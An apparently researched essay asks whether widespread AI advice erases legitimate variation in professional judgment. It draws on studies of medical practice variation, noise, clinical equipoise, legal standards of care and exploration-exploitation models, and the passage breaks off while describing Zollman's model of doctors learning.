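# Does widespread AI advice erase legitimate variation in professional judgment?

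## What makes a difference in professional judgment legitimate

Practice variation means differences in how practitioners handle similar cases that the cases themselves do not explain. One lawyer may advise settling a case that another would take to trial, and two teachers may choose different methods for the same struggling reader. Researchers have studied practice variation most closely in medicine. Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) describe more than five decades in which patients with the same condition received markedly different care depending on which clinician they saw. They add that artificial intelligence seemed like a solution, since an algorithm would give the same answer every time. Whether that consistency is an improvement depends on why the practitioners differed.

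Two physicians might treat sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection injures its own organs, in different ways. One has a patient in intensive care with dangerously low blood pressure and gives large volumes of intravenous fluid first. The other has a very similar patient but holds back on fluid and gives an early vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains that excess fluid can collect in the lungs, that vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, and that it remains unclear which treatment doctors should favor at the start.

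The two physicians might differ for any of three reasons:

- **Error.** The physician who gave fluid overlooked a scan showing that the patient's lungs were already filling. Shown the scan, she would change the plan herself.
- **Fit to the client or the setting.** One patient has asked to avoid more invasive treatment, or one hospital cannot safely monitor a vasopressor drip overnight. Each plan suits its own bedside.
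- **Unsettled evidence.** The wishes and the wards are alike, nobody has missed anything, and the physicians still disagree because the research leaves the question open.

Variation is legitimate when it comes from fit or unsettled evidence and informed peers would accept each approach. Unsettled evidence does not make the options equally good. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that some sepsis decisions are better than others, even though the person deciding cannot necessarily know which at the time. A good enough trial could therefore end the disagreement about fluids, but it could not settle what a particular patient wants. The two lawyers may likewise differ because one has misread a filing deadline, which is an error, because one has a client who dreads publicity, which is a matter of fit, or because one wants to run an argument that no court has yet ruled on, which is an unsettled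 question.

### Wennberg's categories of care

The physician John Wennberg, of Dartmouth Medical School, built the best-known scheme for telling these reasons apart on a large scale. His term "unwarranted variation", quoted in the literature review *Addressing unwarranted variation*, covers differences that illness, medical evidence and patient preference cannot explain. His long-running project, the Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care, compares how doctors treat older Americans in 306 hospital regions. *Unwarranted Variations in the Quality of Health Care* (Wennberg and Peters, 2002) sorts medical services into three categories by what drives their use, and sets a separate standard in each for how many patients should receive a service.

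| Category | Medical theory | Medical evidence | Local supply | Patient preferences | Right rate of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective care | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak | Virtually everyone in need |
| Preference-sensitive care | Strong | Variable | Variable | Strong | Whatever informed patients choose |
| Supply-sensitive care | Weak | Weak | Strong | Variable | Unknown; the authors take low-use regions as the benchmark |

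Effective care has proven benefits and involves no serious trade-off, so almost every patient should want it. One example is beta-blockers after a heart attack. In the regions studied, the share of ideal candidates who received them ranged from 5 to 92 percent. Refusals and rare medical reasons against the drug explain a little of that gap, but nearly all of it is error.

Preference-sensitive care involves at least two acceptable treatments with different risks and benefits. For localized breast cancer, trials have shown that survival is the same after lumpectomy, which removes the tumor, and mastectomy, which removes the breast. A woman who chooses lumpectomy keeps her breast but needs radiation, which mastectomy would avoid, and has a higher risk of the cancer returning in the same place. Sometimes the risks and benefits are also uncertain. In 2002 few trials had compared surgery, radiation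 and watchful waiting for early prostate cancer, and Wennberg and Peters likened the patient's choice to a wager.

Wennberg and Peters concluded that variation in preference-sensitive care is not legitimate merely because every option is acceptable. Patients commonly left the choice to their physicians, and the treatment they got often depended more on local medical opinion than on what they needed or wanted. If one surgeon always performs mastectomies and another nearby always performs lumpectomies, each operation is defensible, but the difference doesn't reflect what their patients need or want. Variation among doctors is at best a rough substitute for fitting care to each patient. When researchers gave patients balanced information and let them choose, the patients generally chose surgery less often than patients in usual care received it.

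Supply-sensitive care includes repeat visits, hospital stays and intensive care near the end of life. Textbooks offer little guidance on how often to provide these, so their frequency depends on local capacity. Across regions, the number of hospital beds per head statistically accounted for about half of the variation in admissions for medical conditions (R² = 0.56). The studies that Wennberg and Peters reviewed found no better outcomes where patients received more of such care. This category does not fit neatly into the three reasons. The number of beds is a fact about the setting, but no physician would defend an admission by saying that a bed was empty, whereas a hospital's inability to monitor a drug safely is a reason to choose a different drug.

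### Noise

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein focus on variation that is error. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, Sibony defined noise as "the unwanted variability in professional judgments" and stressed the word "unwanted". If two doctors give the same patient different diagnoses, at least one of them is wrong. Kahneman distinguishes noise, the scatter of errors, from bias, their average.

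Their book divides the scatter into three types. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, illustrates them with examples from different professions. Level noise is variability in people's average responses, as when some judges generally sentence bank robbers more severely than others do. Pattern noise is variability in how individuals respond to specific cases, as when insurance underwriters price the same policy differently. Occasion noise is variability within one person, such as a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

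Suppose Judge A sentences two robbers to 2 and 4 years, and Judge B sentences the same two men to 6 and 4. Judge A averages 3 years and Judge B averages 5, and that difference is level noise. The judges also disagree about which robber should get the longer sentence, which is pattern noise. The variance between the judges (the average squared distance from their mean) is 4 for the first robber and 0 for the second, so it averages 2. Level noise and pattern noise each contribute 1. If Judge A saw the first file again a month later and gave 3 years instead of 2, the change would be occasion noise.

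The calculation would give the same result if Judge A had noticed something about the first robber that Judge B had missed. Calling the variation noise assumes that the two sentences should match. Sibony accepted that variability is sometimes desirable, but not in professional judgment. His example was diagnosis, where his position is easy to accept because a correct answer exists. It is much harder to accept for the choice between lumpectomy and mastectomy, which is also a professional matter.

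### Equipoise

The standard term for disagreement that comes from unsettled evidence is equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which of several options is better. The idea comes from research ethics, where a doctor who knows that one treatment is superior must offer it, and so may not assign patients to treatments at random in a trial. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, argued that the field had been applying this rule to the wrong kind of uncertainty.

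On the usual reading of equipoise, which Freedman called theoretical equipoise, the evidence for two treatments has to balance exactly. That balance rarely lasts, because one early result or a hunch tips the investigator toward one treatment, and strictly speaking the trial should then stop. Freedman cited a breast cancer trial that closed for lack of patients, largely because the investigators themselves had a preference between the treatments.

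Freedman instead proposed clinical equipoise, which places the uncertainty in the expert community. It exists when competent clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better, and each camp recognizes that the other has evidence on its side while still thinking its own view correct. An individual doctor can hold a firm preference throughout, as long as she recognizes that colleagues she considers responsible and competent prefer the other treatment. Freedman held that an ethical trial must begin in clinical equipoise and have a design that could reasonably be expected to end it. Equipoise ends when the results are so strong that no open-minded clinician who knew them would still favor the losing treatment.

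Freedman's argument rests on a view of medicine as social, in which a clinician's private hunch carries no ethical weight until the clinician can back it with evidence that would convince colleagues. Disagreement among experts is the visible sign of an open question, so if experts came to agree for some reason other than evidence, an open question would look settled. Freedman had no reason to consider this problem in 1987.

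### How the law marks off acceptable difference

Courts have to decide which differences informed peers would accept, usually after a patient has been harmed. Under the English rule from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. Since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a court may in rare cases reject the medical opinion supporting the doctor because it cannot withstand logical analysis.

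The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) illustrates the test. Neil McCulloch, aged 39, died of a condition in which fluid around the heart stops it from filling. His family argued that the cardiologist should have offered him an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. One expert testified that doctors usually prescribe such drugs even to a patient without pain, because reducing the inflammation reduces the fluid. Another saw no benefit in them for a patient without pain and considered McCulloch's stomach trouble a reason not to prescribe them. No randomized trial had settled the question. The trial judge found neither view unreasonable or illogical and held that he could not simply prefer one of them. The claim failed, as did two appeals.

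The test only partly governs what doctors must tell patients who are choosing a treatment. Since *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), doctors must tell patients about a treatment's material risks and about reasonable alternatives, and courts, not the profession, decide which risks are material. The family in *McCulloch* wanted courts to decide which alternatives are reasonable as well. Otherwise, their counsel argued, what a patient hears will vary with the doctor. The judges declined, and gave the example of ten treatments, each of which some responsible doctors would consider possible. If a patient's doctor considers only four of them reasonable, and responsible medical opinion supports her, she must discuss all four, not just the one she prefers, but may leave out the other six. By the same logic, a colleague with equally respectable support for a different four would also meet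 the duty by discussing those, so English and Scottish law accept some variation even in which treatments patients are told about.

American law long used a cruder marker, which was what physicians customarily do. In *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, Peters (2024) objects that this protects obsolete habits and exposes doctors to liability when they move ahead of their colleagues. University physicians often complained to him that it was safer to "stay in the pack" with discredited methods than to depart from them. By 2000, roughly forty percent of states had adopted the language of reasonable care instead. UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care* notes that in 2024 the American Law Institute, whose restatements of the law many courts follow, finalized a standard for medicine that custom informs but does not determine. Peters observes that the Institute's restatement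 for lawyers still uses normal professional practice as the standard.

When doctors disagree about treatment, most American courts apply a rule known as "two schools of thought" or "respectable minority". The courts differ on how much support a school needs. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), a patient had suffered nerve damage after a surgeon used a tourniquet on his leg. The jury found for the surgeon after the trial judge told them that the backing of a "reputable and respected" body of experts was enough. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ordered a new trial, holding that a school of thought also needs a "considerable number" of followers. It set no figure, saying only that the followers need not be a majority but must be more than a small minority. Arizona, Florida and Washington require only a respectable minority.

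The choice between these versions matters for any approach that is losing followers. If the rule depends on the quality of the support, a sound but unpopular method remains defensible. In Pennsylvania, a practitioner using that method could lose the complete defense because enough colleagues had stopped using it, even with no new evidence against it.

Wennberg and Peters propose that the legal standard depend on the category of care. Failing to give effective care would count as negligence even where most doctors fail to give it. For preference-sensitive care, either option would meet the standard as long as the patient made an informed choice. Doctors who order fewer supply-sensitive services than other doctors nearby could use the respectable-minority rule as a defense.

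### How to measure spread

Spread is how much decisions on the same case differ across practitioners. Variance measures it for numerical judgments, such as prison terms or premiums. Choices among distinct options have several common measures of spread, which do not always rise and fall together.

Suppose ten practitioners see the same case and can choose among options A, B, C and D. At first four choose A, three B, two C and one D. The simplest measure counts the distinct choices, here four. Entropy also takes account of how evenly people divide. With *p* as the share choosing each option, it is

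H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

which runs from 0 bits when everyone agrees to 2 bits when people split evenly over four options. Pairwise agreement is the chance that two practitioners picked at random made the same choice. Ten people form 45 pairs. The four who chose A make 6 matching pairs, the three who chose B make 3, and the two who chose C make 1, so agreement is 10/45, or 22 percent.

Now let opinion shift toward A, first moderately and then strongly.

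| Choices (A, B, C, D) | Distinct choices | Entropy (bits) | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4 | 1.85 | 22% |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.36 | 47% |
| 8, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.72 | 64% |

After the moderate shift, agreement has more than doubled but the number of distinct choices is unchanged. A study that reported only that number would find no convergence, meaning no fall in spread. After the strong shift, no one chooses C or D any more. The agreement figure alone would not show this, because a split of 8, 1, 1, 0 gives almost the same figure, 62 percent, even though C is still in use.

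These numbers don't show whether the lost difference was error. If A is prescribing a beta-blocker to an ideal candidate and the other options omit it, the bottom row describes a large improvement. If A is a plain mistake, eight physicians now make it. If A is mastectomy and the case represents many women with different preferences, the same row describes patients receiving an operation that some of them would not have chosen. If A is giving fluids first in sepsis, the eight physicians may have settled on the better plan or the worse one, and fewer patients now receive the alternatives that could show which it is.

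The figures also don't show what caused the shift, which might be a new trial, a persuasive colleague or a tool that everyone consults. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on different algorithms that make similar errors. Ten practitioners using ten different AI products can therefore still form a monoculture if those products tend to be wrong on the same cases and in the same direction.

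## How much practitioners differ, and how much of it is error

The oldest measurements of practice variation concern tonsillectomy, the surgical removal of the tonsils, in children. In the 1930s, medical officers inspected English schoolchildren and referred some of them for the operation. The *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for Acton*, which gives figures for 1932, compared neighboring districts around London and found the widest variation in how many children supposedly needed it. Acton's medical officer blamed the inspectors' differing views and doubted that anyone could write a standard they would all accept.

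J. Alison Glover, a government physician, extended the comparison nationwide in *The Incidence of Tonsillectomy in School Children* (1938). Rates differed more than tenfold between districts and did not correlate with poverty, overcrowding or climate. In the London suburb of Hornsey, operations fell to about a tenth of their earlier number after a new school medical officer arrived. The children's health could not have improved that much so quickly, so the new officer almost certainly caused the drop. Glover's figures could not show whether the old rate or the new one was right.

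*Physical Defects* (American Child Health Association, 1934), a survey of 1,000 New York schoolchildren, suggests how such rates arise. Of these children, 611 had already had their tonsils removed. Physicians examined the other 389 and recommended the operation for 174. A second group of physicians examined the remaining 215 and recommended it for 99. A third group examined the 116 still left and again recommended it for nearly half. The physicians seem to have been choosing the worse half of whatever group they saw, rather than applying a fixed standard for a diseased tonsil.

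### From Vermont to the Dartmouth Atlas

Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973), in *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, turned such comparisons into a method. They grouped Vermont towns into 13 areas according to the hospital that residents mostly used, then counted operations, beds and spending per resident. They counted by where people lived, so a hospital that drew patients from far away did not inflate the figures for its own town. Tonsillectomy rates ranged from 13 to 151 per 10,000 people. They took the spread as a sign of considerable uncertainty about how well different kinds and amounts of care worked. *Modus Operandi* (1984), in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, summarized Wennberg's later, more general view that the range of variation reflects how far physicians disagree about the best way to diagnose and treat common conditions.

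To test whether differences among patients explained the gaps, Wennberg and Fowler surveyed Vermont households. Their paper, *A Test of Consumer Contribution to Small Area Variations in Health Care* (1977), reported too little difference in illness or access to doctors to account for them. Researchers had the same dispute over the Dartmouth Atlas, which applied the Vermont method to the whole country. In 2010 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, spent an average of $14,423 per enrollee in Miami and $7,819 in Minneapolis, after adjustment for age, sex and race. The adjustment did not account for how sick people were, and the economist Louise Sheiner argued in 2014 that patients' characteristics might explain most or all of the variation.

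Doctors who order more tests also find and record more disease, so two equally healthy populations can have different recorded rates of disease. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016), in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, estimated that about half of the geographic variation in measured health was an artifact of this kind. Adjusting for recorded diagnoses would therefore attribute some differences in doctors' behavior to differences in patients' health.

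### Following patients who move

Finkelstein and colleagues got around the problem by tracking patients who moved between regions. If Miami's high spending comes entirely from its doctors and hospitals, the care a Miami patient uses should drop at once to the Minneapolis level when she moves there. If the spending comes entirely from Miami's residents, she should use as much care as before. If her use drops halfway, patients and places each account for half the gap.

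The data covered 2.5 million Medicare patients between 1998 and 2008, about half a million of whom moved once. The model for the logarithm of a patient's yearly use of care was

*y* = α (patient) + γ (place) + τ (year) + controls + an error term

α stays the same when a patient moves, while γ depends on where the patient lives. α includes everything lasting about the patient, even unrecorded illnesses and unmeasured attitudes. The estimates are sound as long as people with rising medical needs do not systematically move to high-spending areas.

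Patients' use of care changed in the year they moved by about half the difference between the two regions, then stayed almost flat for up to nine years. The change was about as large for moves to high-use regions as for moves to low-use ones. Both patterns are evidence against the idea that patients simply carry old habits or half-finished treatments with them. In the full model, patients accounted for 47 percent of the gap between regions above and below the median, and places for the rest. Patients accounted for only 30 percent of the gap between Miami and Minneapolis, though that estimate is much less precise. By these figures, the same person would use about 59 percent more care in Miami than in Minneapolis.

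The split also depended on the kind of care. Patients accounted for 71 percent of the regional gap in emergency room visits, which they can decide on themselves, and 9 percent of the gap in diagnostic tests, which doctors order.

None of these percentages measures error. Finkelstein and colleagues warned that the part due to place could reflect waste from doctors' disagreements or a sensible distribution of equipment and expertise. The part due to patients mixes sickness with preference, and they could attribute only about half of it to measured health. Giving every region the same patients would remove 56 percent of the variance between regions, while giving every region the same place effects would remove 72 percent. These figures add up to more than 100 percent because patients who use a lot of care tend to live in places that supply a lot. Regional averages also hide any disagreement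 between doctors within a region.

*Geographic Variation in Healthcare Utilization* (Badinski, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2024) narrowed down what "place" means by following physicians who moved as well as patients who moved. It attributed at least a third of geographic variation to how intensively physicians treat similar patients. An earlier version estimated that physicians mattered three times as much as all other supply-side factors combined. That result fits poorly with Wennberg and Peters's emphasis on hospital beds. Beds may matter partly through the habits doctors form where beds are plentiful, but a doctor who keeps those habits after moving is no longer responding to local supply.

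### Physicians' beliefs and patients' preferences

Doctors may treat intensively because it pays, because colleagues expect it or because they think it works. In *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019) surveyed doctors to try to separate these reasons. They gave 598 cardiologists and 967 primary care physicians written descriptions of the same hypothetical patients, so differences between patients could not explain differences in their answers. They also asked 2,882 Medicare enrollees what care they would want.

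One of the hypothetical patients was a 75-year-old with the most severe class of heart failure, who had symptoms at rest despite full medication. Guidelines advised against implanting a defibrillator in such a patient, yet 62 percent of cardiologists would recommend one most or all of the time. Only 29 percent would discuss palliative care, which aims at comfort, that often. The researchers called doctors who consistently recommended intensive treatment beyond the guidelines "cowboys" and those who consistently raised palliative care "comforters". About a quarter of the doctors were cowboys, a little over a third were comforters, and a few were both.

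The researchers then compared the doctors' answers with actual spending in 74 regions. The shares of cowboys and comforters, together with how often doctors scheduled routine follow-up visits, statistically explained more than 60 percent of the regional variation in spending during the last two years of life. Patients' stated preferences alone explained 20 percent, and added almost nothing once the doctors' answers were in the model. Money did not seem to be the main motive. Only 9 percent of doctors reported responding to their practice's financial incentives in the past year, and payment arrangements did little to predict who was a cowboy. Practice type mattered more, since doctors who worked alone or with one partner were more likely to be cowboys than those in group or hospital-based practices. Together, all these factors explained only a small part of the difference between doctors,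 and the researchers attributed the rest to beliefs.

Regions with more cowboys spent more on Medicare patients who had heart attacks, but the doctors' answers did not predict whether those patients survived the year. The researchers studied 560,392 of these patients to check whether cowboys were unusually good at intensive treatment, because that might have justified using it.

Cutler and colleagues used these results to make the most explicit estimate of error in the literature on regional variation. They calculated that if there were no cowboys, every doctor were a comforter and everyone followed the guidelines on follow-up visits, end-of-life spending in these regions would fall by 35 percent and spending after heart attacks by 12 percent. They called the calculation conjectural. It measures spending due to beliefs that the evidence does not support, not the share of decisions that are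 wrong.

It is debatable how much of the 35 percent is error. A rough calculation from their regression attributes about two fifths of it to the cowboys, whose recommendations contradicted clear guidance. The rest comes from doctors' failure to discuss palliative care and from frequent follow-up visits. Failing to discuss palliative care with someone who has an even chance of dying within a year is hard to defend. Seeing a stable patient every three months, when the guideline allows four to twelve months between visits, is a much milder departure, and some patients may want it.

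The survey may also understate how much patients' preferences matter, because each region contributed about 20 patients and most of them were imagining a situation they had never faced. Sheiner objected that doctors who work among sicker people might read the descriptions with their own patients in mind. Cutler and colleagues replied that doctors in the poorest regions were, if anything, less inclined to schedule early visits, and that a defibrillator would suit a poorer and sicker patient even less. They could not explain where the doctors' beliefs came from.

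### Skill and thresholds in radiology

Two doctors with the same beliefs about treatment can still decide differently because one is better at diagnosis. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu separated the effects of beliefs and skill in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022). They studied radiologists at US Veterans Health Administration hospitals who read emergency patients' chest X-rays for pneumonia. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the patient's chance of a pneumonia diagnosis from 8.9 to 12.3 percent.

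A gap like that has two possible sources. One radiologist may have a lower threshold, diagnosing pneumonia on weaker evidence because missing a case seems worse than a false alarm. Or one radiologist may be less skilled at telling sick lungs from healthy ones. Economists had usually assumed that the whole gap came from differences in thresholds.

The method relies on emergency patients being assigned to radiologists almost at random within a given hospital and type of shift, since each patient gets whoever is on duty. Over thousands of patients, each radiologist therefore sees about the same proportion of true pneumonia cases. Differences between patients that are missing from the researchers' data average out too.

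To find out who had been wrong, the researchers counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within the next ten days. False alarms are harder to detect, because a patient who recovers after pneumonia treatment looks the same whether or not they had the disease.

The last step compares misses with diagnoses. Suppose three radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays, and 100 of the patients in each group have pneumonia.

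| Radiologist | Diagnoses | Correct diagnoses | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 85 | 5 | 15 |
| B | 120 | 92 | 28 | 8 |
| C | 120 | 75 | 45 | 25 |

A and B could be equally skilled. B diagnoses pneumonia more readily, catching seven more cases than A but raising 23 more false alarms. Which of them is right depends on how bad a missed case is compared with unnecessary antibiotics. C diagnoses as many patients as B but misses more cases than either colleague. A lower threshold can't explain why C diagnoses more patients than A and also misses more, because lowering a threshold can only reduce misses. If radiologists who diagnose more also tend to miss more, that is therefore evidence that they differ in skill.

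Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also tended to miss more of it. In their full model, skill explained 39 percent of the variation in diagnosis rates, and most of the variation came from differences in the radiologists' thresholds for diagnosing pneumonia. Skill explained far more of the variation in missed cases, nearly 80 percent according to SIEPR, the Stanford institute where two of the authors work.

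The model also implied that less skilled radiologists do well to set lower thresholds. A radiologist who has trouble reading scans, and who believes that a miss is worse than a false alarm, should call more doubtful cases positive. Requiring the same threshold for everyone would make diagnosis rates more alike, but it would stop less skilled radiologists from taking this precaution. In the paper's simulations, policies that raised skill did better than uniform guidelines.

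The design still has limitations. Some patients who returned within ten days may have caught pneumonia after the X-ray, and other patients may have gone to a hospital outside the system. The researchers could not observe false alarms directly, so the exact split between skill and threshold depends on the model's assumptions, though the positive relation depends on them much less.

Other research on doctors is consistent with this. Currie and Macleod (2018) distinguished skill at performing procedures from skill at deciding who needs them, and found better outcomes among patients whose doctors responded more to information about their condition. In their model, better diagnosis would help every patient while reducing the number of intensive procedures. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* similarly separates differences in doctors' scanning rates into how much their patients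 stood to benefit and how inclined the doctors were to test anyone. In its data on scans for blood clots in the lungs, choosing the wrong patients did more harm than scanning too many.

### Judges and underwriters

Asylum cases in the United States allow a comparison almost as clean as the radiologists' shifts, because immigration courts generally assign cases to judges without regard to merit. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag analyzed about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. In the Miami court, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88 percent.

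Suppose that each claim has one correct answer in law and that both judges receive the same mix of claims. If 40 percent of applicants deserve asylum, the strict judge wrongly refuses at least 35 percent of all applicants and the lenient judge wrongly admits at least 48 percent. These error rates add up to at least 83 percent, so the judges are wrong in at least 41.5 percent of cases on average. That minimum is the same for any share of deserving applicants between 5 and 88 percent, the two judges' grant rates, but the share determines how much of the error is each judge's. The calculation therefore doesn't show which judge is worse. It also overstates the error to the extent that the law's test, a "well-founded fear" of persecution, allows more than one lawful answer.

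Insurance cases aren't randomly assigned, but an insurer can compare its underwriters, the employees who set premiums, by having them price the same cases. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, describes an audit in which underwriters did this independently with realistic case files. The median difference between two underwriters' quotes was 55 percent of their average, roughly the gap between quotes of $8,000 and $14,000. Executives had typically expected about 10 percent.

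That spread has no obvious legitimate source. The underwriters worked for the same firm, with the same appetite for risk, and saw identical files. Their mistakes do not cancel out, because a quote that is too high loses the customer and one that is too low loses money on the policy. But the audit measured only how much the quotes differed, so it would have found perfect agreement if every underwriter had underpriced flood risk by the same amount. Only customers' later claims could reveal that mistake or show which underwriters had priced well.

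### Psychotherapy, where the schools tie

Psychotherapists differ more openly than underwriters do. A cognitive behavioral therapist treats depression by working on present thoughts and habits, while a psychodynamic therapist looks for recurring conflicts in the patient's relationships and past. Their theories partly contradict each other, so an observer might expect one group to get clearly better results.

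Decades of trials have mostly failed to show that any one psychotherapy works better than the others. *A Meta-Analysis of Outcome Studies Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies* (Wampold et al., 1997) pooled comparisons between treatments that trained therapists had delivered with the intent to help patients. The differences clustered around zero, as they would if all the treatments worked equally well. Even on the assumptions least favorable to that conclusion, the typical difference was about 0.2 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percent of the variation in patients' outcomes.

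Patients' outcomes seem to depend more on the individual therapist than on the therapist's school. Scott Baldwin and Zac Imel (2013), reviewing studies of therapist effects, attributed about 5 percent of the variation in outcomes to which therapist a patient saw. Imposing a single school to reduce error in psychotherapy would therefore remove the most visible difference between therapists, which has little bearing on outcomes, and leave the differences in skill that matter more.

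Some later reviews found that cognitive behavioral therapy worked better than other schools of therapy for certain anxiety disorders. Even when two schools have equal average results, individual patients may do better with one than the other. If half of all patients did better with one school and half with the other, a trial that assigned them at random could find no average difference, yet matching each patient to the right school would still help everyone. Trials that compare only averages cannot distinguish this from a case in which the choice of school makes no difference to any patient.

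### From difference to error

Disagreement between practitioners proves that someone is wrong only if the question has one right answer. Reading a lung X-ray and pricing a given insurance risk very nearly meet that condition. Even in these cases, the size of the difference is a poor guide to the amount of error, because two radiologists with identical diagnosis rates may be diagnosing different patients.

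Practitioners know things about their clients that no database records, but that alone doesn't show that the differences between practitioners reflect wisdom. A doctor who fits care to the patient will treat different patients differently. That gives two doctors no reason to differ on average when they are randomly assigned the same kinds of patients. The skill that Currie and Macleod measured appears as variation within one doctor's practice, while most of the variation in this literature is between doctors.

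There is a better case that differences between regions reflect good judgment. Cutler and colleagues cite research in which heart attack patients gained more from procedures to restore blood flow in regions that performed many of them, as one would expect if hospitals do more of what they are good at. A surgeon in such a region would be right to operate on a patient whom an equally sensible doctor elsewhere would treat with drugs. But Cutler and colleagues found no such advantage for cowboys in their own test, so the explanation needs to be tested separately for each treatment.

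None of these designs isolates disagreement over questions that the evidence leaves open, such as the one that divided intensive-care physicians in the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu needed later diagnoses to identify missed cases, and Cutler and colleagues needed guidelines to identify unsupported beliefs. Without such a standard, researchers can't distinguish a physician who is right before the evidence shows it from one who is mistaken.

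The case for AI as a remedy also depends on having a standard for correct answers. Ostrovsky and colleagues treat the variation they describe as unwarranted, and say it appears in nearly every field of medicine and has persisted through decades of standardization. They also report that AI assistance improved clinicians' average performance in randomized trials. Such an average is good evidence about error on tasks that researchers can score, such as reading an X-ray. But if a trial scores only one of two acceptable treatments as correct, every physician who switches to that treatment will appear to have improved.

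## How a field learns from practitioners who do things differently

Much of today's standard practice began as a departure from an older standard. Surgeons learned that lumpectomy is as safe as mastectomy partly because some had stopped performing mastectomies before anyone could prove that this was wise. Most departures don't turn out so well. A field therefore needs enough departures to find the good ones, without harming too many clients with the rest.

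### Exploration and exploitation

The organizational theorist James March described this trade-off in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), and it is usually known by his terms: exploration, the search for new possibilities, and exploitation, the use and refinement of what already works. An organization that only explores puts resources into experiments but gains little from them, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a mediocre method. March expected organizations to lean toward exploitation because its rewards are surer and come sooner. People also get better at whatever they already do, so a superior method can do worse than a familiar one simply because nobody has practiced it.

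Suppose 1,000 doctors each treat 20 patients a year for the same disease. The standard treatment succeeds in 60 percent of cases. An alternative succeeds in 70 percent, but after a few unlucky early cases the doctors believe it succeeds in only 55 percent. If they all use the standard treatment as a result, it fails for 2,000 more patients a year than the alternative would. The doctors don't discover their mistake, because none of them uses the alternative and so they get no new results that could correct their belief.

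Now suppose that 50 of the doctors disagree and give the alternative to all their patients. After a year the field can expect about 700 successes among 1,000 patients on the alternative, and 11,400 among 19,000 on the standard treatment. The standard error of the difference between the two success rates is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 19,000) ≈ 0.015

so the 10-point gap is about 6.7 standard errors, far more than chance would produce. That settles the matter only if the two groups of patients are comparable. A single dissenter would learn much less. With 20 patients, she has about a 23 percent chance of seeing 12 successes or fewer, which would look no better than the standard treatment.

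A doctor who shares the common belief has little reason to join the 50. Suppose her figure of 55 percent averages two possibilities: a one-in-four chance that the alternative succeeds in 70 percent of cases, and a three-in-four chance that it succeeds in only 50 percent. If she gives it to 20 patients, she should expect one fewer success. If the year's results show which possibility is true, every later patient gains 2.5 percentage points on average, which is a quarter of a 10-point improvement. That is half a success a year for her own patients and 500 a year for the whole profession, compared with 50 lost during the trial. The profession should run the trial, but each doctor does best if 50 others run it and she reads the results, which economists call free riding.

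Exploration also burdens patients, who have not agreed to help the profession learn. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) describes how exploring for the benefit of a system's future users may burden the current user, who would rather have whatever looks best now. Freedman's clinical equipoise eases this conflict, because doctors who honestly disagree will try different treatments as a group without any of them giving patients a treatment she thinks is worse.

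Mathematicians study these choices as bandit problems, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses among machines with unknown odds and sees a result only from the machine just played. A greedy player always picks the machine with the best record so far. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) gives the classic example of this strategy failing. The player tries two machines once each, and the better one happens to lose while the worse one wins. The better machine's record then stays at zero, so the player never goes back to it.

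More initial data helps less than one might expect. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) models a long line of people who each see all earlier results and choose once, for their own benefit, and proves that all but a few can end up choosing the worse option. When the two options are nearly equally good, the proven minimum chance of this failure shrinks only with the square root of the number of initial trials, so four times as many trials would only halve it.

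March's model describes groups that learn from a shared source. Fifty people hold beliefs about 30 features of the world. An organizational code, which represents the organization's rules and received wisdom, also contains beliefs about those features. People gradually adopt the code's beliefs, while the code shifts toward the majority view of people whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. The group ends up knowing more when people adopt the code slowly, because the code can improve only by drawing on people who deviate from it. When they adopt it quickly, everyone soon agrees, and any remaining errors become permanent.

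Slow learners contributed most of these improvements, but fast learners got most of the benefit. March saw no obvious reason for anyone to choose to learn slowly while others learned fast. New recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but where people adopted the code quickly, a moderate flow of recruits also made it more accurate. When the world kept changing and no one left, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then sank to the level of chance.

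### When a field agrees too soon

In March's model, people and the code only imitate each other, and nobody tests a belief against the world. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a model, adapted from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, in which doctors do test their beliefs. Each doctor chooses between a familiar treatment that everyone knows works half the time and a new one that works 50.1 percent of the time. The doctors begin with random beliefs about whether the new treatment is better. In every round, each doctor gives her preferred treatment to 1,000 patients, then uses Bayes's rule to update her belief based on her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. If every doctor comes to prefer the old treatment, learning stops because no one is producing data about the new one.

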